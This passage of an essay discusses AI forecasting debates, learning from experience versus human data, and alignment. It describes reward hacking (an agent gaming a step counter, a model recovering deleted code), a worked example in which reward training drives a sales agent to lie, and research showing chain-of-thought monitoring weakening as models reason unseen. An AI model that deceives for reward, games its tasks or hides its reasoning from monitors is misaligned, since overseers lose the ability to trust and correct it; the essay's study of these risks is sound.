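The third step makes the conceptual ceiling much less important. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mostly care whether a method works. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because much of the groundwork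 already existed.

Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Patel cites METR, an independent organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that AI is speeding up research that people still direct, but it is some way from replacing the researchers.

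The last step is the weakest. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. But measuring a missing ability is much easier than finding a way to produce it. John Carmack's agents have been failing the video game test for some time. Loss on unseen text gives a quicker signal, but it measures how well a model predicts human writing, and a model could keep improving at that without learning much on the job.

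### Erdil's longer estimate

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10% to 20%. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the same scenario above 50%, and expects today's inefficient learning to improve rapidly once AI does the research.

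A small difference in assumptions can lead to these different forecasts. Suppose the first doubling of AI software's efficiency takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% longer, because researchers find the easy improvements first, ten doublings take 26 years.

Sutton's view of learning, if correct, would favour the slower forecast. A program can test thousands of training methods inside a data centre, but an agent that has to learn from the physical world must wait for things to happen there. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that the time real-world experiments take could naturally slow AI's improvement.

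Erdil's forecast has also moved closer. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away, though that term may not mean quite the same thing as full automation. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If robots built on pretrained models can fold laundry that fast, that will be some of the first good evidence about whether the ceiling holds in physical work.

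### What a human prior contributes to safety

Human data might make an agent safer as well as more capable. A pretrained model usually reasons in a language that people can read, using concepts they share. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, produced a number for each possible move but no explanation. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

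Shared concepts also help a system understand what people want. If Silver and Sutton's fitness agent knew nothing about people, it might discover that the step count rises fastest when the user puts the tracker on a dog. A language model would know that this misses the point. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes predicts that failures like this will become common again with the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

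However, knowing what people want is different from wanting to provide it. A pretrained model could understand that the dog trick is cheating and still use it if training had rewarded it for doing so.

Silver and Sutton also see safety advantages in learning from experience, because an agent that keeps learning can detect that people are unhappy with it and change its behaviour, and its designers can correct a bad reward gradually. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such agents care about people or follow their instructions.

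### Byrnes on imitation and reward

Byrnes thinks an agent that learned everything from reward would be much more ruthless than one that learned by imitating people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he predicts that such an agent would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its interests, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. Most people and language models are reasonably decent, which seems to be evidence against this prediction. Byrnes's explanation is that people have evolved social drives and language models copy people, whereas the agent would have neither source of decency.

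Suppose an agent sells printers and gets a reward of 1 for each sale. If it tells the truth about the cost of ink, 30% of customers buy. If it lies, 40% buy, but one lie in 20 is discovered, and the agent loses a point for it. Lying earns an average of 0.35 per customer and honesty earns 0.30, so an agent that only maximizes reward will lie. An agent that imitates human salespeople will lie about as often as they do. If they lie 3% of the time, it will be far more honest than the agent that maximizes reward.

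Reinforcement learning can remove this advantage. Under the formula for training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for an agent that starts out lying 3% of the time is to lie 8% of the time if the penalty strength is 0.05. This rises to 82% at 0.01 and to practically always at 0.001, the strength DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The starting model's honesty lasts only if the penalty is strong, the training is short or lying doesn't increase the reward.

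Some of Byrnes's readers are more hopeful. One, commenting on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggests that a language model trained further by reinforcement learning might pursue goals single-mindedly, but that those goals could be human-like because the model began by imitating people. The printer example doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that training rewards only sales. The same reader points out that Byrnes doesn't expect this kind of system to reach superintelligence, and wouldn't consider it safe if it did. Byrnes therefore accepts much of the sceptic's argument about language models, but is more worried than most people about what replaces them.

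Another reader, replying to Byrnes's essay on Silver and Sutton, leans towards thinking that developers will have to solve much of the cheating problem before they can build extremely capable systems. A model that cheats on its training tasks doesn't learn the skills they are meant to teach. Cursor, for instance, had a good commercial reason to stop its model from recovering deleted code from a leftover file. But this incentive applies only when cheating makes the product worse, and the company that owns the printer agent might see only rising sales.

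### Whether reasoning stays readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why people can learn something from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. On hard tasks, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer. On easier tasks, it may tend to write them down anyway. In either case, someone who reads the text may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

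Both reasons are becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), which covers AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about six minutes.

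Better pretraining seems to be one of the main causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured base models by their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the network's design also increased this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to reason without writing it down.

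The prior a model gets from pretraining on human data is therefore an unreliable safety feature. Pretraining on text gives a model the habit of reasoning in words, but as the model gets better at predicting text, it needs to write down less of its reasoning. Developers can't avoid this just by doing less reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has mixed effects on how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, though very hard problems brought almost no gain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had found no meaningful harm from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use, but the company's November study found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought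 Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly chosen reward can also make the reasoning less informative. The printer agent has this kind of reward, because it is rewarded for sales but its designers also want honesty.

Even so, a language model's reasoning is likely to remain easier to follow than that of a system that never learned a human language. Developers can also preserve some of this advantage by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. OpenAI found that such a model is easier to monitor and can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing power to reach each answer.
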